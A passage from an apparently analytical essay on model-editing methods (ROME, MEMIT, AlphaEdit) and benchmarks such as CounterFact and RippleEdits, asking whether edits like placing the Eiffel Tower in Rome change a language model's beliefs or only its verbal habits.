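The layer returns (1, 0) for k*, so the gap v* − Wk* is (−1, 1). C⁻¹k* is also (1, 0), and its dot product with k* is 1, so Λ equals the gap, (−1, 1). The matrix Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to W gives W′, with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

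W′ maps k* to (0, 1), as intended. It still maps the key (0, 1) to (0, 1), because that key is perpendicular to k*. But the key (0.6, 0.8) points partly in the same direction as k*, so the edit changes its output from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4), an unintended shift of 0.6 times the gap.

In general, the edit shifts the response to any key k by the gap multiplied by (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*. C can reduce unwanted shifts for some keys, but only by increasing them for others. Suppose many stored keys were large in both entries, so that C had rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The same edit would then shift the response to (0.6, 0.8) by only 0.2 of the gap, but it would shift the response to (0, 1), which it previously left unchanged, by half the gap in the opposite direction.

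So an edit affects inputs with similar keys, which are not always the inputs that the new fact has implications for. If the key for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 0) and the key for the Louvre is (0.6, 0.8), an edit that places the tower in Rome also changes what the layer returns for the Louvre, although the tower's new location implies nothing about the Louvre. If the key for "Paris" in a question about the city's landmarks is (0, 1), the layer returns exactly what it returned before, although the answer should no longer include the tower.

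Questions that do name the tower produce the right key, so the outcome depends on v*. The search for v* rewards the word "Rome" and includes no term for Italy. If the vector it finds resembles those the model produces for buildings in Rome, the answer "in Italy" may come with it. Both the belief-change reading and the reading on which the name has a new sense predict this. If the vector makes the model output "Rome" and does little else, the model has only a verbal habit. The equations allow either kind of vector, so only tests can show which one the search found.

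### The standard scores

Meng and colleagues measured their hallmarks of knowledge with CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements for editing methods to insert. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the original one when it completes the edited sentence. Paraphrase score, or generalization, is the same share measured on rewordings of that sentence. Specificity, or neighborhood score, uses prompts about other subjects for which the original object is correct, such as the Louvre when the edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris. It is the share of these prompts on which the model still gives the original object the higher probability.

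After a single ROME edit, GPT-2 XL scored 100.0% on efficacy, 96.4% on paraphrases and 75.4% on specificity, compared with 78.1% on specificity before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains one layer on the new sentence, also scored 100.0% on efficacy but only 40.4% on specificity, so the model often gave the new object for neighbouring subjects too.

These scores measure less than their names suggest. Efficacy compares two objects, so a model that gives "Rome" a probability of 2% and "Paris" 1% passes. The paraphrases keep the subject's name, and therefore its key, which makes them easy for a method that works through that key. None of the three scores asks about an entailed fact, such as the tower's country. (Some benchmarks use a stricter rule, on which the right answer must be the model's single most likely continuation.)

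Meng and colleagues did look at longer text. They edited GPT-2 XL to hold that Pierre Curie, a physicist, worked in medicine. The edited model wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine, while it still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit. This is some evidence against the verbal-habit reading, since a habit of saying "medicine" would be unlikely to produce Lister and vaccines. But this is a chosen example, and "vaccine" often appears near "medicine" anyway. Over 50 edits, 15 volunteers compared ROME's text with text from a model fine-tuned under a limit on how far each weight could move. They were 1.8 times as likely to judge ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

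### Many edits at once: MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME inserts one fact, and damage accumulates when an editor repeats it. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts together. Call the keys of the new facts K₁, and let R be the matrix of gaps between the wanted values and the current ones. Within one layer, MEMIT adds

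Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

to W. C₀ plays the part of C in ROME, multiplied by a constant that sets how much the old memories count against the new ones.

According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference is that ROME treats the new value as an exact constraint, whereas MEMIT minimises the error on old and new facts together. In the toy case, with C₀ as the identity matrix and the single key (1, 0), MEMIT would return (0.5, 0.5) for that key, halfway between the old value and the new one. It would also disturb the similar key (0.6, 0.8) half as much as ROME did.

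MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. For each fact, it first finds the hidden state that the subject's last token should have after layer 8 for the model to give the new object. The edit to layer 3 makes up a sixth of the difference between the current state and this target, the edit to layer 4 makes up a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which makes up the rest. MEMIT recomputes the keys after editing each layer, because each edit changes the inputs to later layers.

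With 10,000 edits in GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on efficacy, while ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three measures. Each test is a choice between two objects, so 50% is chance level. A model in that state has no particular belief about which city the tower is in. It is the clearest candidate in this literature for the no-determinate-content reading, though the cause is damage to the whole model and not the content of any one edit.

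MEMIT and ROME both treat "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" as separate facts that need separate edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time and found that specificity fell continuously as edits accumulated, as it had with ROME, although MEMIT erased far fewer of its earlier edits than ROME did.

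*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) restricts the directions in which the weights may change. Let K₀ be the keys of the facts to preserve, which the method estimates from 100,000 random Wikipedia facts. If a weight change Δ satisfies ΔK₀ = 0, the layer returns the same values for those keys as before. AlphaEdit ensures this by multiplying every change by a matrix P, which removes any component along directions that the preserved keys use. The remaining directions are called the null space.

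If (0, 1) were the only key to preserve in the toy case, P would have rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and an edit could still use the first direction freely. If (0.6, 0.8) were also on the list, the two keys would cover the whole plane and no edit would be possible. A real model has a milder version of this problem because its stored keys use nearly every direction at least slightly. Fang and colleagues count a direction as unused when its eigenvalue, which measures how heavily the keys use it, is below 0.01, so the protection is approximate.

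The table gives the CounterFact percentages that these papers reported. They come from models that were small compared with those released a few years later.

| Model and number of edits | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, one edit | None (unedited) | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, one edit | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, one edit | None (unedited) | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
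| GPT-J, one edit | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 edits | ROME, repeated | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 edits | MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B, 2,000 edits in batches of 100 | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA3 8B, 2,000 edits in batches of 100 | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, closely matched AlphaEdit's scores on the three original models and found that it also worked on Qwen2.5. It failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, possibly because these models arrange their feed-forward layers differently. After 5,000 edits, efficacy had dropped to about 48 or 49% on all four models they tested with that many edits. After 10,000 edits, efficacy on GPT-J had recovered to 97.8%, which they could not explain.

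Suresh and Hariharan's finding about generated text matters more for the question of belief. After 2,000 edits the models still passed the probability tests, but the text they generated was incoherent. Suresh and Hariharan could not establish whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused this. Whatever the cause, a model can give "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris" in 99 cases out of 100 and still be unable to write a sensible paragraph about the Eiffel Tower.

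AlphaEdit also has a problem that better engineering would not fix. It treats every fact outside the batch of edits as something to preserve or ignore. If the preserved sample contains a fact about Paris that the tower's move would make false, the method protects the outdated fact. More generally, these editing methods treat changes outside the requested facts as damage, while a person who changes their mind about the tower would expect some of their other beliefs to change too.

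### Does an edit rewrite the stored fact?

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as support for their hypothesis. Edits worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, where causal tracing had found the largest effects. This suggested that the edit replaced the old fact where it was stored. But they had compared averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison fact by fact.

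*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) used 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, it measured the tracing effect at several layers, edited the fact at the same layers, and recorded how much of the possible rise in the new object's probability the edit achieved. If edits work by rewriting a fact where it is stored, they should work best where tracing finds it. At layer 6, ROME's default layer in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

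ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible rise at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result when they measured success by paraphrases and by specificity, and when they used MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. They also tried other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a known fact, where knowing the fact's location ought to help. Across these variants, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the editor trained the model to give the right answer from a noisy subject, which closely resembles causal tracing. The experiments covered short English prompts and models of up to six billion weights, so larger models might behave differently.

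Hase and colleagues do not dismiss causal tracing, which helped to show that the last subject token is the place to intervene. Tracing identifies where a running model carries information about a fact, whereas editing requires knowing where a change will alter the answer. They explain ROME's success by saying that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. This explanation partly agrees with the conjecture of Meng and colleagues that the middle layers are interchangeable, but it means that a successful edit does not show where the old fact was stored.

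If an edit can work outside the layers where the model mostly recalls a fact, that weakens the claim that the edit rewrites a stored belief. Suppose tracing finds that GPT-J recalls the Eiffel Tower's city mostly in layers 16 to 20. ROME changes layer 6 and leaves the weights of those later layers unchanged, yet the model now answers "Rome". The old association may well survive in the later layers, and prompts with keys unlike k* could still bring it out. The verbal-habit reading predicts this, as would David Lewis's picture of separate fragments.

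The result does not show that the model lacks the new belief, though, because a new belief doesn't need to be stored where the old one was. A woman whose friend has moved house may remember his old address and still believe that he lives at the new one. She will send letters there and allow for the longer journey when she visits. Hase and colleagues do remove one reason to expect the new fact to have the old one's connections. If the edit had overwritten the old fact in place, we might have expected "in Rome" to lead to "in Italy" as "in Paris" had led to "in France". Without that assumption, the connections need testing one by one.

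## The Eiffel Tower in Rome: word or thing

In *But is it really in Rome*, Thibodeau tested some of these connections by hand on GPT-2 and, in some cases, GPT-J. After the Eiffel Tower edit, the model still wrote about the Colosseum when a prompt started from Rome without naming the tower. He concluded that the editor would have to insert the reverse fact separately.

When the prompt did contain the name, the edit could be too strong. He counted how often GPT-2 mentioned a city when continuing "The Eiffel Tower is", and it mentioned Rome much more often after the edit than it had mentioned Paris before. Someone who changes their mind about where a building stands doesn't usually start mentioning its location more. The difference was less clear with other cities, and he could not explain why it varied.

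### Cheese, fromage and cheddar

Thibodeau hoped that an edit would change what the model held about a thing, whatever word the prompt used for it. To test this, he edited GPT-2 to output that cheese comes from cow dung instead of cow's milk. Prompts with the word "cheese" gave the new answer, but prompts with the French word "fromage" gave the old one. This result needs a baseline from the unedited model, because GPT-2 learned almost entirely from English text and may never have connected the two words. If it hadn't, "fromage" and "cheese" would be like Pierre's "Londres" and "London", and the failure would be little evidence about the edit.

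He then tried "cheddar", "feta", "gouda" and other English names for cheeses, and found that the edit to "cheese" had changed the answer for some of them. Next he edited each word in turn and measured how the probabilities shifted for all the others. The edit to "cheese" lowered the log-probability of "milk" for "cheese" itself by 8.13, which makes "milk" about 3,400 times less likely if the logarithms are natural. It also lowered the probability of "milk" at least a little for every other cheese.

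If cheese comes from dung, so do cheddar and feta, but cheddar coming from dung would imply nothing about feta or about cheese in general. The edits did not follow this pattern. An edit to "cheddar" changed the answer for "cheese" more than for "cheddar" itself, and it affected the other words more than the edit to "cheese" did.

ROME's update formula makes such a result unsurprising. An edit to subject a shifts the layer's response to subject b by s(a, b)/s(a, a) of the gap, where s(a, b) = kₐᵀC⁻¹k_b measures how far their keys overlap. Because C is symmetric, s(a, b) equals s(b, a), so an edit cannot spread between "cheddar" and "cheese" in one direction only. It can still spread unequally, because s(a, a) differs between subjects. If, to use invented numbers, s is 1 for "cheddar" with itself, 4 for "cheese" with itself and 1.2 for the pair, then an edit to "cheddar" shifts "cheese" by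 1.2 times the gap, which is more than it shifts "cheddar", while an edit to "cheese" shifts "cheddar" by only 0.3 of the gap. Later layers also affect the final probabilities, but the pattern could arise from the keys without any reasoning about kinds of cheese.

Thibodeau calls these results finicky. They changed with the prompt and the strength of the edit, and he tried only a handful of words. He warns that it is easy to be overconfident in interpreting them.

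### Names and descriptions

In another test, Thibodeau edited the model to change the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The model answered "English" when the prompt used her name, but "French" when the prompt identified her by a film she had appeared in. He also changed Jeff Bezos's language to French. Prompts with Bezos's name always gave "French", but when Thibodeau replaced the name with "founder of Amazon", he described the result as "not exactly what I was hoping for".

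The belief-change reading predicts that an edit will also affect prompts that describe the subject without naming it, so the Darrieux result counts against that reading. But this is one example, and the film alone may have suggested French, regardless of the actress. The result could also arise because ROME changes a single layer. If the model identifies the person described only in higher layers, it does so after the edited weights have been applied.

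### Capitals, toothaches and plural verbs

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for similar failures across hundreds of facts. They edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B and checked whether each edit met two conditions.

One condition is symmetry. If the capital of Canada is Rome, then Rome is the capital of Canada. To test this, the model was edited to complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", then prompted with "Rome is the capital of" to check whether it gave "Canada" a higher probability than "Italy". In the reverse test, the model was edited to make Ottawa the capital of Italy, then asked for the capital of Italy.

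The other condition concerns synonyms. They edited the completion of "Anaxagoras works in the field of" from "philosophy" to "linguistics", then checked whether the model preferred "linguist" to "philosopher" when prompted with "Anaxagoras is a". The table gives the percentage of edits that changed the completion of the edited sentence and the percentage that also passed the further test.

| Test | Facts | GPT-2 XL: edited sentence | GPT-2 XL: further test | LLaMA-2 7B: edited sentence | LLaMA-2 7B: further test |
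|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry, edit to a country's capital | 703 | 99.79 | 25.17 | 100 | 33.64 |
| Symmetry, edit to the country a city is capital of | 234 | 96.37 | 23.71 | 100 | 33.40 |
| Synonym, field of work to occupation | 568 | 99.82 | 52.35 | 100 | 58.36 |

The test with Canada and Rome is too strict. Rome could still be Italy's capital under the edit, so someone who accepted the edit could still complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". The test with Ottawa is fairer because countries normally have one capital, so anyone who accepted that Ottawa is the capital of Italy would stop naming Rome. The scores were almost the same on both tests, which suggests strictness is not the main reason they are low.

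A synonym score of 52% means that the edit carried over in many cases, even though it is close to chance for a choice between two occupations, because an unedited model would usually prefer the old occupation. Scores for the models before the edit would make it easier to say how many cases carried over.

An edit can also fail when the subject is reworded. After an edit to "To treat my toothache, I should see a", GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and "odontalgia". In the Anaxagoras test, only the answer was reworded. The prompt kept the subject's name, so the edited layer received the key that the edit had targeted. In the toothache example, rewording the subject changed the key. A better v* might therefore fix the Anaxagoras failure but not the toothache one.

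Niu and colleagues also applied the editing tools to grammar. They first looked for "knowledge neurons", the few units in the feed-forward layers that contribute most to a particular answer, in BERT, an older Google model that fills in blanks. In sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", one neuron mattered for "these" and "those", and another for "this" and "that". When they set the plural neuron to zero, plural words such as "several" and "two" became less likely. So did "scattered", which is only more common with plural nouns. But suppressing neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word.

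A ROME edit made GPT-2 XL complete "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The model then also wrote "is" after "The authors near the dancers", but it kept a plural verb after the control, "The pilots near the dancers". The edit changed only sentences about "the authors" and left intact the rule that plural nouns take plural verbs.

### Do the edited layers hold knowledge?

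Meng and colleagues concluded that the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network store factual associations. Niu and colleagues think these layers hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge, because the same tools edit both grammar and facts, and because in both cases the change follows particular words without carrying over to their synonyms or logical equivalents.

Being able to edit facts and grammar with the same tools is weak evidence that factual edits change only verbal habits. A proofreader can correct a wrong date and a wrong verb with the same pen, though only the first is a factual error. A model edited to write "the authors is" has clearly acquired a verbal habit rather than a new belief about authors, but that doesn't settle what the edit about Canada did. A factual edit has consequences that can be checked, such as which country the model places a city in.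 The grammatical edit may have some too, since a model that now took "the authors" to be one person might go on to write "he", but Niu and colleagues do not report testing this.

Their evidence about synonyms and symmetry is stronger, but it comes from facts that ROME inserted, so it cannot by itself show how the model stores facts it learned in training. Hase and colleagues found that an edit can succeed in layers where tracing does not locate the fact, which is another reason not to infer the nature of a learned fact from an inserted one. The neuron experiments are better evidence here because BERT learned those patterns in training. The effect on "scattered" suggests that the plural neuron responds to which words occur together, not to the grammatical rule. However, the experiments concern agreement in BERT, not geography in GPT-2 XL.

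The whole model might hold knowledge even if no feed-forward layer did. Niu and colleagues come close to saying so. They note that the rest of the model, not the neurons they found, determines the final answer, and they recommend editing the whole circuit that produces an answer, including attention. So their data support a narrower conclusion than the one they draw, namely that the answers ROME inserts depend heavily on wording. Finding out whether this is true only of edited facts requires testing unedited ones.

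### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues ran such a test in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They invented celebrities and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The sentences put the name first for some celebrities and the description first for others. Each set had 30 facts, each in 30 wordings. They then asked the model about the facts in both orders, using new wordings.

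When the question followed the order of the training sentences, the largest model answered 96.7% of questions correctly for facts that began with the description and 50.0% for facts that began with the name. When the question reversed the order, it answered 0.1% and 0.0% correctly. The correct name was no more probable than a random name from the dataset. Larger models, more paraphrases and extra facts in both orders did not help.

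In a test on real people, GPT-4 could name a parent of 79% of 1,000 celebrities, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This result is more tentative because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and it may have learned to avoid some questions about private individuals. GPT-4 easily infers "B is A" when the prompt states "A is B", so it can make the inference but does not apply it to facts stored in its weights.

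The cause seems to be left-to-right training. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training on "A is B" rewards the model for predicting B after A but never for predicting A after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. In that model, one block of the weight matrix holds the forward links and another holds the reverse links. If the training data contain only forward facts, the reverse block stays at zero, so the right answer to a reversed question gets the same score as every wrong one. This matches the finding that the correct name was no more likely than a random name.

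Other training methods can reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, whose training includes filling gaps in text, scored about 80% on one reversed task, while Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, keeping names and other chosen phrases in their normal order. These models did far better on reversed questions.

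A model that cannot reverse "A is the father of B" may still know what "father" means. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text about invented families. For some families, the text included "A is the father of B" but not "B is the son of A". Under the best training conditions, the models could answer "B" to "Who is the son of A?" more than 95% of the time. This required connecting "father" with "son", but the models still went from A to B, as in training. They did much worse when the question required going from B to A. Diffusion models, which do not write from left to right, did not show this drop. So the relation words had their normal conceptual role, and the order of recall caused the failure.

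A model that answers questions in both directions may still store a fact and its reverse separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compares two training methods that hide words and make the model recover them. On the invented celebrities, these methods reached 86.4% and 45.0% on reversed questions, but the score fell to zero when training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for. In the feed-forward layers, the activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. A linear classifier could not distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to certain other facts, which were unrelated in one model and about the same subject in the other. This suggests that the models stored two entries, although a linear classifier could have missed a more complicated link.

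### What reversal failures show about edits

If unedited models also fail to recall facts in reverse, the symmetry results are weak evidence that editing broke anything. ROME teaches the model to say "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is located in", just as ordinary training would, and both leave the reverse direction unchanged. A model can also store a fact as two entries and still believe it. If its entries for "the capital of Canada" and "Ottawa is the capital of" agree, it may behave exactly as someone with the belief would. The problem arises when an edit changes one entry but not the other.

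An edited fact differs here from an ordinary fact that the model cannot reverse. The GPT-3 that learned about Daphne Barrington can only guess at random when asked who directed her film, whereas the edited GPT-2 XL gives the old answer. So the first model has a gap in its knowledge, as Mrs T did, while the edited model contradicts itself. People also tend to recall things less well backwards, as with the alphabet, although Berglund and colleagues know of no case where people fail as completely as these models.

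The reversal curse cannot explain failures in prompts that keep the edited sentence's order, such as "To treat my tooth pain, I should see a", where the subject comes first and the answer last. It also cannot explain why the edited model places Anaxagoras in linguistics but still calls him a philosopher. It may explain part of the result for Danielle Darrieux, since a prompt that describes her by a film requires the model to get from the film to her name, and its training text may have mostly mentioned her name first. The toothache example is therefore the clearest evidence that an edit can attach to a word instead of a thing, though it would be useful to know how often this happens across many subjects. Later benchmarks test this directly with other names for the same person or place.

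### What the name stands for

After the edit, "Eiffel Tower" may refer to the same tower, which the model now places in Rome, or to some other object in Rome. There may also be no settled answer about which one it refers to.

There is some evidence for the second possibility. When prompted with the tower's name, the edited model wrote that it is "right across from St Peter's Basilica in Rome, Italy". The edit hadn't included the basilica or the country, and a bare habit of saying "Rome" would not obviously produce them. But the text fits equally well with a speaker who uses "Eiffel Tower" to mean a building in Rome and one who is mistaken about where the Parisian tower is.

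On Kripke's view of names, the edit does not change what "Eiffel Tower" refers to. A name refers to whatever people originally gave it to, and later speakers inherit that reference from the people they learned it from. GPT-2 learned "Eiffel Tower" from people writing about the tower in Paris. The experimenters who chose the new sentence were also using the name for that tower, and they chose the sentence because it is false. No one gave the name to a tower in Rome. Some philosophers would object that a model trained only on text cannot refer to anything. If so, the name had no reference in GPT-2 before the edit, and the edit could not have changed it.

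A theory that ties meaning to use has to account for how the model writes the name as well as how it responds to it in prompts. When a prompt asks about Paris without naming the tower, the edited model still puts the Eiffel Tower there. Someone who had started to use "Eiffel Tower" for a building in Rome would not list it among the sights of Paris. The meaning-change reading would therefore require the name to have its new sense when the model reads it and its old sense when the model writes it. Ambiguous words don't work that way, since both senses of "bank" are available to people when they read and when they write.

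Both uses can also appear in a single passage. ROME's change takes effect only once the name is in the text, whether the user or the model put it there. So a passage that begins with the sights of Paris may reach the Eiffel Tower and then switch to Rome. Thibodeau found an example in which Rome seemed to enter the text as soon as the tower was mentioned. No single location for the tower would fit the whole of such a text. If such passages were common, they would support the no-determinate-content reading, but nobody has counted them in these tests. Otherwise, the model answers Rome when the tower is named and Paris when it isn't. The man with the fever was never that predictable. The cheeses come closer to his case, because the answers about them changed with small differences in the prompt.

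The plausible readings of the tower edit are therefore that it changed a belief or that it changed a verbal habit. The text about the basilica supports the belief reading. The Darrieux example, the toothache example and the model's overuse of "Rome" support the habit reading, although a habit that also produces text about a basilica must be richer than a child's song. A defender of the belief reading can still compare the model to Pierre, and we could test that comparison by telling the model that the tower beside the Seine is the Eiffel Tower.

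With ROME, this test needs a control, because the added sentence contains the name that triggers the edit. The control prompt should mention the Eiffel Tower without identifying it with anything, as in "The Eiffel Tower appears on many postcards. The iron tower beside the Seine is in the city of". If only the identifying sentence changes the answer to "Rome", the model is using the information that both descriptions refer to the same tower. If the postcard sentence changes it too, the name alone is enough to change the answer.

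## New siblings: the RippleEdits tests

The tests on capitals and occupations checked one consequence of each edit, but a real change of belief would have many. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called RippleEdits, which has on average between 19 and 27 questions per edit. "Ripple effects" are the changes an edit should cause in other facts. The paper's running example gives the singer Prince a new sibling, a Member of Parliament called Nicholas Carminowe.

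### Six kinds of question about Prince

| Criterion | Question after the edit | Answer that should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who are Nicholas Carminowe's siblings? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | One is a Member of Parliament |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
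| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Preservation | Who else is a sibling of Prince? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Mattie Shaw, as before |

Logical generalization applies a rule about the relation, here that if one person is another's sibling, the reverse is also true. Compositionality I combines the new fact with a fact about the new sibling. Compositionality II refers to Prince as the founder of the record label instead of by name. Preservation and relation specificity check that the edit has not changed other facts.

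The question about Prince's mother is a poor test because the answer depends on whether he and Nicholas are full brothers. If they are, they have the same mother, so either Prince's mother or Nicholas's has to change. If they are half-brothers through their father, neither has to change. Cohen and colleagues' illustration keeps Mattie Shaw as Prince's mother, but one of their rules for generating questions would give him his new sibling's mother. In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) notice the same ambiguity about fathers, so they write down both possible updates and let the user choose. The symmetry question is the fairer test because Prince is Nicholas's sibling in either case.

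Cohen and colleagues took their facts from Wikidata, a public database. The abstract gives a total of 5K edits, but the counts in the paper add up to 4,000: 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. A later paper that pooled the subsets had 4,686 edits. The recent facts are real. For the others, the benchmark replaces the true object with a false one of the same type. One edit, for example, makes Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina the wife of Bill Gates.

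Cohen and colleagues then scored each model only on edits that had worked, meaning the model gave the new object when asked directly. They also dropped questions that relied on facts the model had not known before the edit. If an edit gave someone a new mother, for example, they checked that the model could name her children before asking about the person's new siblings. On recent facts, 29% of the questions remained for GPT-2 XL and 55% for GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. On popular facts, 71% and 94% remained.

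If a model fails one of the remaining questions, missing knowledge doesn't explain the failure, because the model had the new fact and the facts to combine with it. However, the model may never have combined facts of this kind, even before the edit, so the filter is not a full baseline. The filter also gives each model its own set of questions, so comparisons between models are only rough.

### Results from 2023

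Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to turn an ordinary training update into a small targeted one. These methods averaged between 38% and 66% across the six criteria. ROME edits to GPT-J scored 53.8% on logical generalization for random facts but only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that facts about famous subjects are harder to change consistently because more facts depend on them.

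Aliases were the exception, with scores of at least 86.8% in every setting. This seems to count against the conclusion from the toothache example, that an edit can attach to a word instead of a thing. But "Prince Roger Nelson" contains "Prince", and Cohen and colleagues give no separate score for aliases that share no word with the edited name. Descriptions worked much less well. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL answered only 37.7% of the compositionality II questions correctly. *SUIT* (2025), which introduces a newer editing method, reports a larger gap for 100 popular edits. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model answered all the alias questions correctly but none of the compositionality II questions. All three methods in that test scored zero on compositionality II, which may be because there were very few questions or the scoring was faulty, so the true gap is probably smaller.

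A model can also score high on alias questions, and pass many others in RippleEdits, merely by becoming more likely to repeat words from the edit. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) found in *PropMEND* that the edited sentence contains a correct answer to every alias and compositionality II question in RippleEdits, and to 55.2% of the logical generalization questions in their test set. "Who are Nicholas Carminowe's siblings?" is one of these logical generalization questions, because the edit mentions Prince.

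Liu and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to train all the weights of a one-billion-weight Llama model on each new fact, then scored the two kinds of question separately. Accuracy rose from 11.6% to 76.0% on propagation questions whose answer was in the edited sentence, but fell from 9.2% to 7.8% on those whose answer was not. This is close to what the verbal-habit reading predicts. However, the model was small, and Liu and colleagues did not filter out questions about people it had never learned about, so some of these failures are due to missing background knowledge.

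### How the edited models failed

Scores alone don't distinguish a model that kept its old answer from one that gave a new wrong answer, so Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures by hand for each combination of model and method. "No effect" means the model still gave the original answer. "Abstaining" means it wrote something like "unknown" or "a mystery". "Noise" means it gave a wrong object or unrelated text. The table includes their in-context editing baseline, which states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

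| Model | Method | No effect | Abstaining | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ROME | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-2 | In-context editing | 32% | 27% | 41% |
| GPT-NeoX | ROME | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-NeoX | In-context editing | 10% | 65% | 25% |
| LLaMA | ROME | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |
| LLaMA | In-context editing | 11% | 71% | 18% |

The verbal-habit reading and Lewis's picture of separate fragments both predict "no effect". But no-effect cases make up only about a quarter of ROME's failures, so a habit that changes nothing else can't explain them all. The edit would also have to cause unintended changes to other subjects, which ROME's formula allows whenever two subjects have similar keys.

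Abstaining fits the belief-change reading best, because the model no longer gives the old answer but hasn't worked out the new one. Similarly, someone who learns that a friend has changed jobs may stop saying that she works in Leeds before they know where she works now. But an abstention is still a missed inference, because the filter kept only questions whose premises the model had.

Noise supports the no-determinate-content reading only if the answers about a single edit don't fit together. Cohen and colleagues pooled failures from many edits, so their percentages can't show whether this is the case. Some of the answers counted as noise may also come from verbal habits. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) edited models so that they gave Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship as Syrian, then asked what language he speaks. The models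 tended to answer "Syria". Cohen and colleagues' definitions would count this as noise, but a habit of saying "Syria" after DiCaprio's name would produce the same answer.

No category covers a change in word meaning. If "sibling" had come to mean something like "colleague", the wrong answers would form a distinct pattern, with the model naming Prince's fellow musicians as his siblings. Finding that pattern would require reading all the answers about one relation together.

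### Siblings and footballers

Someone who says that Nicholas is Prince's sibling but denies that Prince is Nicholas's seems not to understand the word "sibling". Cohen and colleagues also expect that when an edit moves the footballer Lionel Messi from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, his country of residence will change too. But a player can live in one country and play in another. Someone who thinks that Messi plays for Miami but still lives in France understands "plays for", though the belief is unusual.

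The symmetry of "sibling" may be part of the word's meaning, while the inference from a footballer's club to the country he lives in rests on an ordinary belief about how footballers live. A failure of symmetry would be some evidence that the edited model no longer means sibling by "sibling". If an edit moves Messi to a Miami club and the model still places his home in Paris, its beliefs are at worst incomplete. RippleEdits does not separate these two kinds of inference. Cohen and colleagues wrote rules for each relation, so that changing a person's mother, for instance, also changes their siblings, aunts and uncles. They report scores by criterion, model and subset, but not by relation, so their results don't show whether meaning-like inferences fail more or less often than factual ones.

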